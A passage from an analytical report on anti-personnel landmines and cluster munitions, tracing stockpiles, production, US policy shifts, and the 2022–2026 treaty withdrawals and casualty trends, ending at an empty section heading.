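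The earlier total included 110 million Chinese mines. Chinese officials had often disputed that number, and in June 2014 they told Landmine Monitor that the country held "less than" five million. China also said it had destroyed several hundred thousand old mines over the previous two decades. If both statements are true, China had no more than about six million mines in the mid-1990s, and at least 100 million of the mines in the supposed reduction never existed. Nobody has inspected the Chinese stock, so the new figure rests only on the government's statement, but the old one was an outside estimate with no better support. The figure of more than 225 million mines held by non-signatories, which Bae quoted in 2003, was probably far too high for the same reason.

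The American figure fell from 10.4 million in 2002 to just over 3 million in 2014. A Pentagon document from 2010, which Landmine Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy* cites in a footnote, shows how:

| Category in 2010 | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| Active stock | 3,265,170 |
| Awaiting disposal | 6,528,568 |
| Formerly held in reserve for South Korea | 520,050 |
| Unserviceable or suspended | 190,458 |
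| **Total** | **10,504,246** |

The total is slightly higher than the 2002 figure. The two counts may not cover exactly the same categories, but by 2010 the armed services seem to have mostly moved mines from one account to another. Some mines were being destroyed. From December 2004 a plant in Oklahoma froze and crushed artillery-delivered mines, and in 2014 a company in Texas won a contract to destroy two other types. Landmine Monitor could not establish how many mines either plant had destroyed.

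The active US stock hardly changed after 2010. In 2014 President Obama promised to destroy all mines not needed to defend South Korea, yet an official put the stock at about 3 million in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). The official did not say how many of those mines South Korea's defence required, so nobody outside the government could tell how many the promise covered. Congress had also forbidden the Pentagon to destroy any of the stock until it completed a study of landmine policy.

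Obama's policy ruled out replacing the batteries in American mines, a decision that may eventually reduce the stock more than the promise to destroy it. The mines depend on these batteries, which have a shelf life of 36 years, and the Pentagon expected those in the existing stock to expire between 2014 and 2033.

Russia held the largest stock in 2014, at 26.5 million mines. Landmine Monitor estimated Pakistan's at 6 million and India's at 4 to 5 million. Non-members destroyed some mines, usually while clearing out obsolete ammunition. Members had destroyed more than 55 million by 2021. On this measure, joining the treaty made a large difference, but there is little sign that the treaty influenced states that stayed out.

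### Production and trade

More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines at some time, and 41 had stopped by 2019. Four of the 41 had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Landmine Monitor still listed 11 producers, most of them because they had not promised to stop. It identified only India, Myanmar and Pakistan as likely to be making mines. South Korea said in August 2019 that it had made none for five years.

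In India, purchase orders in a public government database show that private companies supplied parts for the APER-1B mine as late as June 2019. Military officials said the state-owned Indian Ordnance Factories controlled final assembly.

These counts largely reflect policy and may reveal little about actual production, as the listing of the United States shows. The country last made anti-personnel mines in 1997, yet Landmine Monitor kept it on the list of producers until President Obama renounced production in 2014. Landmine Monitor listed it again after President Trump reversed that policy in 2020, and Common Dreams (2021) reported it as one of 12 producing nations.

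States outside the treaties showed the most restraint in the mine trade. At least nine, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, had formal export moratoria, although the American statute lapsed in 2014. In its first twenty years, Landmine Monitor never conclusively documented a transfer of mines between states, but it did find signs of a hidden market. At least five types of mine made in the 1980s have turned up in use in Yemen since 2013, and Iran claims to have stopped exporting mines in 1997 despite evidence to the contrary.

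The trade had largely stopped before the treaty opened for signature. Landmine Monitor attributes its end to the campaign and the stigma it created. The treaty can at most have kept the trade from reviving, and it may well have done so, because by the 2000s more than 150 potential customers had promised never to buy.

### Mines made by armed groups

Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from nearly 10,000 a year when the mine ban treaty took effect to under 3,500 in 2013, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. They then rose to 6,897 in 2018 and more than 7,000 in 2020. Syria, a non-member, had the most in 2020, with 2,729, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *More than 7,000 people injured or killed by landmines*.

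Bromund (2022) argues in *The Biden Administration Is Wrong to Abandon Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty had nothing to do with either trend. He says casualties fell as the wars of the 1980s and 1990s ended and deminers cleared the ground, then rose after 2011 with the wars in Syria, Libya, Yemen and Ukraine. He adds that the treaty disarmed democracies while autocracies and terrorists carried on as before. The timing fits his explanation, and yearly casualty totals are poor evidence of the treaty's effect because they depend heavily on how many wars are going on.

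Of the casualties recorded for 2018, improvised mines caused 3,789, other explosive remnants of war 1,410, and other or unidentified types 1,366. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 332, or about 5 percent. That count is a minimum, since some of the unidentified devices were probably factory-made. Bromund concludes that the weapon the treaty was written for causes little harm, and he uses this to argue that restraint was unnecessary. But the low number is a result of two decades of restraint. Campaigners would expect it if governments had stopped laying factory-made mines and deminers had removed many of the old ones.

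Armed groups' reliance on improvised mines may be partly a result of the ban. Landmine Monitor reported in 2014 that few groups could still get factory-made mines, because the trade had stopped and treaty members had destroyed their stocks. Groups that wanted mines therefore built their own. In Yemen, the national clearance agency reported that Houthi forces laid more than 300,000 mines between 2016 and 2018, and arms researchers found that the Houthis were mass-producing explosive charges, pressure plates and infrared sensors. Colombia's FARC guerrillas were for many years among the world's heaviest users of mines, and gave them up only after signing a peace agreement in 2016.

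By 2021, at least 70 armed groups had promised to stop using mines, but only a handful made that promise after 2014. Cutting off the supply of factory-made mines did not remove the demand, but it has probably saved many lives, because few groups can match an army's output, even if a determined one can make thousands of devices.

### American mine policy under four presidents

The United States is the best case for judging how much a treaty constrains a country that never joined, because its policy is public and changed often. The table is based on accounts by the Lieber Institute and the Congressional Research Service.

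| President | Long-lived mines | Self-destructing mines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–1998 | Korea only | Anywhere, with the aim of stopping outside Korea by 2003 |
| George W. Bush, 2004 | Korea only until 2010, then nowhere | Anywhere |
| Obama, 2014 | Nowhere | Korea only |
| Trump, 2020 | Nowhere | Anywhere |

Bush dropped Clinton's goal of joining the treaty by 2006 because joining would have required the United States to "give up a needed military capability". But he also decided to give up long-lived anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. He treated how long a mine lasted as the humanitarian problem, as American negotiators had in the 1990s.

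Obama began a review in 2009 that at first kept Bush's policy, but his administration reopened it after protests. By 2010, 68 senators had endorsed joining the treaty, one more than ratification requires, but Obama never asked the Senate to vote. The Joint Chiefs still opposed joining. Their chairman, General Martin Dempsey, told Congress in March 2014 that mines were "an important tool in the arsenal". That June the administration announced that it would not make or buy more mines, and in September it limited their use to Korea.

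Robert Gard, a retired general who supported the ban, told the *Boston Globe* that US military officers resisted it partly because they feared giving in would encourage campaigners to go after other weapons. The same article quotes Lloyd Axworthy's estimate that the United States met about 90 percent of the treaty's requirements. The article appears in *Mine Ban Treaty* (Leahy 2014), a speech in which the senator complained that the Pentagon fought to keep mines it did not use.

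Trump's policy of January 2020 let regional commanders authorise self-destructing mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Since 1996 only the president had been able to do so. *Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines* (2020) recounts that when reporters asked what counted as exceptional, a Pentagon official replied that "war is exceptional". When they asked for an example from the previous four years in which a lack of mines had put American troops at a severe disadvantage, he could not give one and said it was "a matter of risk". The European Union called the use of mines anywhere, by anyone, "completely unacceptable".

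### Did the changes of policy matter?

US practice changed much less than US policy. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2014, US forces used one anti-personnel mine that the government knows of, in Afghanistan in 2002. They bought none after 1997 and had no minefields of their own, even in Korea, where the minefields belong to the South Korean army.

*Undermining Norms*, a 2021 Just Security article that Bower co-wrote, used Trump's decision to test whether policy alone had been holding the armed forces back. If it had, they should have started to use or buy mines once the policy allowed it, but more than a year later they had done neither. The 2021 budget contained no money for new anti-personnel mines, and even the new policy described them as a last resort. The article concludes that the norm against mines constrained American practice independently of the president.

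That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The test covered little more than a year, during which American forces fought no battle in which they would have wanted mines. Buying a new weapon also takes longer than that, and in August 2020 the Pentagon told members of Congress that it intended to develop new munitions that would include anti-personnel mines. Bower had predicted that Trump would leave Obama's policy alone because mines no longer mattered enough to the armed forces for anyone to bother changing it, a prediction the article acknowledges was wrong.

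The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were a longer test of whether the United States would avoid using mines, but not a much harder one. American troops there were mostly attacking, patrolling or guarding bases among civilians. Mines help a defender hold ground against a larger force, which those troops seldom had to do.

The Pentagon's designs for new weapons are better evidence of the treaty's influence, because they matched the treaty's limits exactly, which an army indifferent to the ban would have had no reason to do. Spider, a set of munitions linked to an operator's control unit, could originally have worked without the operator, exploding when a victim set it off. That would have made it an anti-personnel mine under the treaty. The army removed this feature so that a soldier always has to fire it. Before 2020, every system the Pentagon was developing in this field complied with the treaty,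 and the United States had spent over $2 billion on alternatives.

The United States kept only the promises for which its armed forces already had a substitute. Bush's 2010 deadline for long-lived mines held because the army could use self-destructing ones instead. Clinton's deadlines of 2003 and 2006 depended on finding alternatives to self-destructing mines, and they lapsed. Under a treaty, the deadlines would have applied whether or not alternatives existed. CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) argues that a president can also abandon a treaty, but less easily than a policy. By Bromund's count, American mine policy changed four times in the 18 years to 2022.

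### Cluster munitions and the one percent rule

In December 2007 the US Congress limited exports of cluster munitions to types that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, and buyers had to promise to use them only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians. In June 2008, weeks after delegates in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the Pentagon set the same 1 percent limit for its own forces' use of the weapons, to take effect at the end of 2018.

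The American rule depended on a test result, while the treaty's ban is based on a weapon's design. King and colleagues' study of the M85 had already shown that such results were a poor guide to failures in battle.

Almost all of the American stock exceeded the limit, so the Pentagon had ten years to replace it. In November 2017, with a year left, it cancelled the deadline and allowed commanders to keep using the older types. It argued that the world had become more dangerous and that the United States needed an advantage over its adversaries in quality and quantity. *Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines* notes that the Pentagon later gave much the same reasons for mines. As with Clinton's deadlines for mines, the promise failed because no replacement was ready.

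American forces almost completely stopped using cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their only known attack with them from then until 2021 was a cruise missile strike in Yemen in December 2009. No comparable invasion followed, so it is impossible to know whether they would have used cluster munitions on that scale again.

### The failed protocol of 2011

The countries that stayed out of the Oslo Process kept negotiating in the CCW. By its review conference in Geneva in November 2011, they had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have remained legal if they met certain technical conditions, and governments could have postponed some restrictions for up to 12 years.

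The United States strongly supported the draft. American officials said it would immediately ban more than 2 million of the country's own cluster munitions and bind the countries holding most of the world's stocks, which had no intention of joining the 2008 treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had made the same argument for the amended mine protocol.

Opponents, including about 50 governments that signed a joint statement, replied that the draft would give legal approval to weapons that most of them had just banned. No treaty on the laws of war had followed a strict rule with a weaker one. The ICRC also opposed the draft. Opponents also pointed out that munitions more than thirty years old were near the end of their useful lives, so the ban would mostly cover weapons that armies were going to scrap anyway. The 12-year delay strengthened their suspicion that the major powers were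 offering little.

The talks collapsed on 25 November, when supporters of a stricter treaty used the CCW's consensus rule to block a weaker protocol. For thirty years the rule had protected the states that wanted the fewest restrictions. Whether they were right to block the protocol depends on what it would have prevented. It would not have bound Syria, which had not joined the CCW and soon became the world's heaviest user of cluster munitions. It would have bound Russia, but most of the cluster munitions Russia was still using were types the draft would have allowed. But it would have made it illegal for the United States to use or transfer its large stock of older weapons, and no policy memorandum could have made them available again in 2017.

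### Syria, Yemen and the end of American production

No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is known to have used these weapons between 2010 and 2021, but non-members used them repeatedly. Syrian government forces began using them in 2012 and carried out hundreds of attacks, operating jointly with Russia from 2015. Government forces or their opponents also used cluster munitions in Libya, Sudan, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh. Non-members therefore showed much less restraint with cluster munitions than with mines.

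Governments that used cluster munitions seldom defended doing so. Syria denied having them. The Saudi-led coalition, which began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen in March 2015, at first denied using one type, the BL755, which Britain had sold to Saudi Arabia decades earlier. In December 2016 Saudi Arabia admitted that the coalition had dropped some BL755s and said it would stop. Such denials show that a government expects criticism, but they are not evidence that criticism prevents attacks, and it did not prevent them in Syria.

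In Yemen the coalition also used the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, made by Textron. Each bomb carries 40 small warheads that are designed to destroy themselves if they detect no vehicle. It was the only American cluster munition that met the 1 percent rule for exports. Human Rights Watch investigated several strikes in 2015 and 2016 and found warheads that had neither fired nor destroyed themselves, some of them still attached to their canisters. The rule also required buyers to keep the weapon away from civilians, but some of the strikes landed near villages.

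The Obama administration stopped deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in May 2016. The next month, a defence appropriations amendment that would have banned these deliveries failed in the House of Representatives by only 12 votes. On 30 August Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, which ended their production in the United States.

Campaigners had spent years asking banks and pension funds to sell their shares in Textron, and several large European funds had done so. Textron attributed its decision to stop making cluster munitions to falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The Pentagon had not bought the weapon for years, so the company depended on exports that Congress and the president could block. The loss of customers therefore explains the decision better than pressure from investors does. The two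 are hard to separate completely, because Textron had a broad civilian business and little reason to accept any damage to its reputation for a product that hardly anyone was allowed to buy.

Singapore never joined either treaty, so it offers some evidence of how investor pressure works without one. In 2002, Norway's petroleum fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering, a listed company partly owned by the state, because it made anti-personnel mines. The company said in 2015 that it no longer made those mines or cluster munitions. If exclusion by investors caused the decision, it took 13 years. India, Pakistan and Myanmar, the three countries that Landmine Monitor thought were still making mines in 2019, made them in state-owned factories, which have no shareholders to lose. This fits the idea that financial pressure works on listed companies, although the three countries also had more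 military reasons than Singapore to keep making mines.

### Which causes explain the restraint

Non-members may have held back because mines and cluster munitions had become disreputable, because their allies had banned them, because investors and customers had disappeared, because they had better weapons, or because they were not fighting a war in which they wanted them. Several of these were true at once in most countries, so comparing one year with another cannot separate their effects. Comparing similar weapons, or similar countries, that differ in only one of these respects helps more.

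Anti-vehicle mines provide one such comparison. They serve much the same military purpose as anti-personnel mines, so better weapons or a lack of wars should have made both less useful, but the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines. After Obama's decision, the United States kept developing new anti-vehicle mines, as Bromund points out, while it stopped buying anti-personnel mines and redesigned Spider. This suggests that the ban affected American purchases beyond any effect of peace or technology. The comparison is imperfect because the United States also considered vehicles the more important target. Nobody appears to have made this comparison systematically for a large group of non-members.

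In 2003 the United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq and laid no mines. An invading army would have made the same choice without any treaty, because cluster munitions help an attacker and mines mostly help a defender. The choice is also consistent with an explanation based on stigma, since only mines were then banned by treaty. Syria relied much more heavily on cluster munitions than on mines for a similar military reason, since its air force could drop cluster munitions on towns the government did not control.

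Alliances may have shaped Obama's policy, which gave up mines everywhere except in Korea. Every other NATO member had joined the treaty by then, and its ban on assistance made American mines awkward in any joint operation. Several allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia and Poland, had made formal declarations to protect their soldiers' right to serve alongside non-members. The alliance with South Korea, however, was a reason to keep mines. South Korea had its own minefields, and in a war an American general would command South Korean troops, so the United States could not have joined the treaty without changing that arrangement or breaking the ban on assistance. Korea was also where the Pentagon most expected to need mines, so the exception alone cannot show whether allies or war plans decided the policy.

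Non-members' statements suggest that they stayed out of the treaty mainly for security reasons. Armenia cited its security environment and reciprocity in 2021, and Azerbaijan said it could not join because of Armenia's military posture. Russia told the General Assembly in 2020 that it shared the treaty's goals but regarded mines as "an effective way of ensuring the security of Russia's borders". Almost every government that defended mines first endorsed the aim of getting rid of them. China, which had abstained on the General Assembly's 1996 resolution, was among 11 non-members that voted for the yearly resolution supporting the treaty in 2020, according to Landmine Monitor's *LM21 Briefing* (2021). No state voted against it. China still kept its mines, so the vote is evidence of a change in what governments were willing to say in public.

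The absence of a major war is the hardest explanation for non-members' restraint to rule out. Between 2003 and 2021, none of the five largest holders of mines had to defend its own territory for long against an army of comparable strength. In December 2001, when India and Pakistan thought such a war was close, they began laying mines almost at once. Governments that faced a serious threat in these years, in Myanmar, Syria and perhaps Armenia, also laid mines. The stigma was strong enough to end exports, discourage new production and influence the design of American weapons at a time when restraint carried little military risk for non-members. Its effect on an army that was losing ground remained almost untested until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

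## Reversals under the pressure of war, 2022–2026

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, starting a long war between large armies over defended ground. No war of that kind had occurred in the treaties' first two decades. Ukraine had ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005, while Russia had never joined it. Neither belonged to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. By the end of February 2026, five European governments had left the mine ban and the United States had dropped most of its own limits on using mines.

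### Mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russian forces have used anti-personnel mines extensively since the invasion, causing thousands of casualties, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Around the city of Kherson, they adapted commercial quadcopter drones to scatter mines, and Human Rights Watch reports dozens of civilians killed and hundreds injured. Some Russian mines destroy themselves on a timer. A Ukrainian whose farm was covered in these mines, quoted by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, said they exploded about 50 minutes apart, all day and into the night.

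FCNL estimates that 105,877 square kilometres of Ukraine are contaminated, more than a sixth of the country. Early estimates for other countries often fell sharply after surveys, and this one may too. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) recorded 275 casualties in Ukraine in 2025, fewer than in Nigeria or Afghanistan. That number is probably much too low, partly because armies at war seldom publish their losses. The same dataset listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, where the final count was 1,891.

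Ukraine's government is still investigating reports that its forces used anti-personnel mines around Izium in 2022, when Russia held the city. By 2025, photos and videos on social media increasingly pointed to new use by Ukrainian troops, though Human Rights Watch could not establish its scale. Public information also suggested that Ukraine was making mines, some for drones to lay.

Both armies also fired cluster munitions from the start of the war, though Russia used them far more heavily. Because neither country had joined the 2008 treaty, only the general rules on protecting civilians limited their use.

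### What the United States sent

In June 2022, four months after the invasion, President Biden replaced the Trump administration's mine policy, which he had called "reckless". The new policy confined American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, ended production and purchases, and banned transfers except for mine detection, clearance or destruction. It also made joining the Mine Ban Treaty a long-term aim. The campaign group USCBL-USCMC (2022) welcomed the policy as a first step, noting that every other NATO member was then a party to the treaty.

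The first test of American restraint on cluster munitions was Ukraine's shortage of artillery ammunition. In July 2023 Biden approved sending Ukraine cluster shells from old stocks that the Pentagon had once planned to stop using by the end of 2018. The administration presented them as a stopgap until factories could make enough ordinary shells. The Pentagon said the types it was sending had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent, which was over twice the limit Congress had set for exports, so Biden used a presidential waiver. Ukraine promised to keep the shells away from towns and to record where it fired them. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision, a minimal response given that the treaty requires members to discourage others from using the weapon.

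The United States then agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine landmines. Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, reports that officials wanted to counter Russia's growing reliance on infantry to attack Ukrainian positions. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed things that could "help slow down that effort", and stressed that the mines would self-destruct. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, replied that American mines were nearly thirty years old, so nobody could predict how often they would fail. Twelve days after the first decision, the administration agreed to send a second batch.

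The transfers broke the administration's own policy, to which it announced a "limited exception", but not the American export moratorium, because that statute had lapsed ten years earlier. Ukraine, however, belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire antipersonnel mines. The first decision came days before the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, where campaigners protested against the decision.

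The military case for the decision was stronger than most earlier American arguments for mines. Ukraine was defending long lines against repeated infantry attacks, and anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, do little to stop infantry. The decision also ended Biden's ban on transfers after 29 months, which confirmed how weak a policy is as a commitment.

### Lithuania leaves the cluster munition treaty

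Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that cluster munitions would help a small army stop a much larger one, and that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon that Russia was using freely.

Lithuania had never relied on cluster munitions, so it had given up little by joining the cluster munition treaty. Membership became a burden only when the government started to plan for a war on its own territory. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that treaty, but all four, like Lithuania, had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Within two weeks of Lithuania's exit from the cluster munition treaty, ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. Finland's prime minister made a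 similar announcement in April.

### Five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

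Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments followed Article 20, under which a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice unless the state is at war at that time.

The wartime rule probably encouraged the five states to leave early, since a government that might need mines against an invasion cannot wait until the invasion has begun to withdraw. Without the rule, some of them might have stayed and kept the option of withdrawing later. But waiting would have left them less time to make or buy mines before a war, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

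All five countries share a land border with Russia, and Finland's is about 1,340 kilometres long. Their governments argue that none of them has enough soldiers to hold such a frontier everywhere, and that mines can delay an attacker until reinforcements arrive. The ministers of the Baltic states and Poland also said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that they wanted their armed forces to be free to choose their weapons. They promised to keep observing the laws of war. They also meant their withdrawal to show Moscow that they would use every necessary means of defence.

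They had a recent example in Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields helped to stall a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the south in the summer of 2023. Blagden's survey of earlier wars had found little sign that mines decided the outcome. The Russian minefields were hard to cross because artillery, helicopters and drones covered them, in keeping with military doctrine.

That experience is stronger evidence for the value of minefields in general than for that of anti-personnel mines. The Russian fields contained large numbers of anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may lay. Anti-personnel mines made the fields harder to clear by hand, but it is unclear from the battle how long the attackers would have taken if those mines had been absent. The banned mines are more clearly useful against infantry, which Russia was increasingly using in its attacks by 2024.

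Critics mostly responded by pointing to the harm to civilians. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* of the ban, Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, warned that clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that mines had any military value that could outweigh the harm. At least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals.

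The countries that lay the mines would bear the consequences themselves, since they plan to defend their own territory. They therefore have more reason than most armies to map minefields and clear them afterwards, as India and Pakistan once did. But a retreating army may lose its maps, and an invader may not respect the markings. The five countries are also still bound by the older rules in the CCW's amended mine protocol, which governments adopted in 1996, shortly before the Ottawa Process began. The protocol requires detectable mines, records and clearance after a war.

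The December meeting's final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this wording was too weak. Prince Mired Raad Zeid Al-Hussein of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that the treaty risked losing its "teeth".

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could have given notice of withdrawal, as its neighbours did, but under Article 20 its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. On 21 July 2025 it announced instead that it would suspend the operation of the treaty for the duration of the war.

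The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Article 1 bans mines "under any circumstances". General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The delegates at Oslo foresaw that a member might be at war, since they wrote a rule for that case. They also rejected a proposal to let states use mines temporarily in exceptional circumstances. If a government at war could suspend its obligations at once, the restriction on withdrawing during a war would have no purpose.

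Several members sent objections to the UN. Ukraine did not attend the December meeting, where members affirmed in the final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to engage further. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) also describes the attempted suspension as unlawful. The legal objection is convincing, but it has had little practical effect because the treaty provides no penalties and few governments want to punish a country for how it resists an invasion.

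Ukraine has a stronger complaint about fairness. Finland could leave because nobody had attacked it, while Ukraine must give up a weapon that the army occupying part of its territory uses every day. The right to withdraw in wartime that the United States sought in 1997 would have allowed Ukraine to leave. But if the treaty excused Ukraine, members fighting much less defensible wars could claim the same exemption.

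Ukraine's choice is also some evidence of the ban's strength. Ukraine could have kept using mines without comment, but its government sought a legal justification and described the measure as temporary, even though doing so drew formal objections.

### The American memo of 2 December 2025

While treaty members were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo reversing Biden's 2022 policy. The Washington Post revealed it on 19 December. In the full text, from the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, Hegseth states that the president had rescinded the policy. He also orders a review and sets interim rules.

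| Subject | Biden policy, June 2022 | Interim policy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where forces may use anti-personnel mines | Korean Peninsula only | Anywhere |
| Buying and making them | Forbidden | Allowed if they self-destruct and self-deactivate |
| Transfers | Only for detection, clearance or destruction | As US law allows |
| Existing stock | Destroy what the defence of South Korea does not require | Destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe |
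| Joining the treaty | Long-term aim | Not mentioned |

Regional commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", the same wording the Trump administration used in 2020. They must inform the defence secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The United States still renounces mines without a self-destruct mechanism, apart from a small number for training. Every activated mine, whether laid by hand or scattered, must be built to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. In these respects the rules are stricter than the CCW protocol.

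The memo argues that mines shield defending troops from tanks and infantry, keep an enemy from outflanking them, and steer attackers into areas where American forces can concentrate their fire. It calls mines a "force multiplier" because they do this with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. It cites no battle or study. As FCNL points out, the GAO report on the 1991 Gulf War found that the Pentagon had no data showing that its mines had caused any enemy casualties or limited enemy movement. The memo's case is more plausible for a defensive war against a large army, a kind of war American forces have not fought for decades.

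The review was supposed to recommend a new policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. On 3 April Human Rights Watch wrote to Hegseth asking what the current policy was. *Amnesty International USA's Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (Klasing, 2026), a letter of 2 June to a congressional committee, still referred only to the December memo. The interim rules remain in force until the secretary signs a replacement, so they apparently still apply.

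Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) treats the change as part of a broader retreat from civilian protection. Hegseth had replaced the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. If the limits on mines were among many restraints that the administration removed, the memo is weaker evidence about the strength of the mine ban in particular.

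### American mines in Iran

American forces appear to have used scatterable mines within four months of the memo. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Four munitions experts told The Washington Post (2026) that photographs from a residential area outside Shiraz in late March showed American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. No other party to the war is known to have these mines. The newspaper said this was apparently the first American use of mines in more than two decades.

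Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people and that some had exploded after being handled, according to CBS News, which could not verify the images. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) later identified Gator dispensers in photographs released by the American military.

Gator dispensers normally carry anti-personnel mines as well. Nobody had reported finding any in Iran, and The Aviationist suggested that the military might have removed them to reduce the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether they had been included. If American crews dropped the standard load, the United States used anti-personnel mines for the first time since 1991, apart from one known use in Afghanistan. If the military removed them, it observed the treaty's distinction between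 the two types of mine even after the government had abandoned its own ban.

The Pentagon also resumed buying cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites media reports that the Pentagon signed a contract worth at least $210 million for new artillery shells from Israel. Textron's decision in 2016 had ended American production, but the army could still order the weapon abroad.

### Production, casualties and membership

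FCNL lists 12 non-members that make anti-personnel mines or have kept the option of doing so, one more than Landmine Monitor counted in 2019. They are Russia, China, both Koreas, India, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar, Vietnam, Singapore, Cuba and Armenia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they intend to start production too. Poland has discussed a stock of up to one million mines, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty. These plans could revive an industry that had almost disappeared in Europe, but it is hard to tell from them how many mines factories will deliver.

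Casualties are also rising. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the Mines Advisory Group, reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84 percent. The figures for the two worst-affected countries come from Human Rights Watch for 2024 and from Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) for 2025:

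| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |
| All other countries and areas | 3,235 | 3,436 | +201 |
| **World** | **6,279** | **6,929** | **+650** |

The treaty withdrawals did not cause the rise in casualties, although Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) puts both in its headline. The earliest withdrawal took effect four days before the end of 2025. Syria's rise equals about 90 percent of the worldwide increase, and one of Landmine Monitor's writers attributed it to civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. They were mostly encountering mines and ordnance left from the war. Any additional casualties from the new policies would appear in later reports.

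Cuts in aid are a more immediate danger to people living near old minefields. The United States remained the largest donor to mine clearance in 2024, but it gave over a third less than in 2023. Human Rights Watch reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid had disrupted clearance work. Clearance teams still destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines that year, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

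More governments are also using mines than five years ago. The 2021 edition of Landmine Monitor confirmed use by only one government, Myanmar's. The 2025 edition documented new use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and by armed groups in at least 13 countries. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines on their border in July 2025, which Cambodia denied. Both countries belong to the treaty.

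The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members in November 2026, leaving 35 states outside it. Membership had reached 166 in 2025, when the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, before five states withdrew and Lebanon joined. According to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, praised Lebanon for joining despite grave threats to its security and urged the states that had withdrawn to return.

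### The cluster munition conference in Laos

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026, the first since Lithuania left the convention. Laos has more unexploded submunitions than any other country, though it has never joined the mine ban. The convention still had roughly 110 members, about 50 fewer than the mine ban.

Clearance of submunitions from past wars was behind schedule. MAG (2026) reported an assessment that no member was on course to finish by the conference. With enough money, nine could finish by 2031, including Afghanistan, Chad, Germany and Lebanon. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, noted new threats that countries would buy cluster munitions and that the weapons would spread.

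### Who left and who stayed

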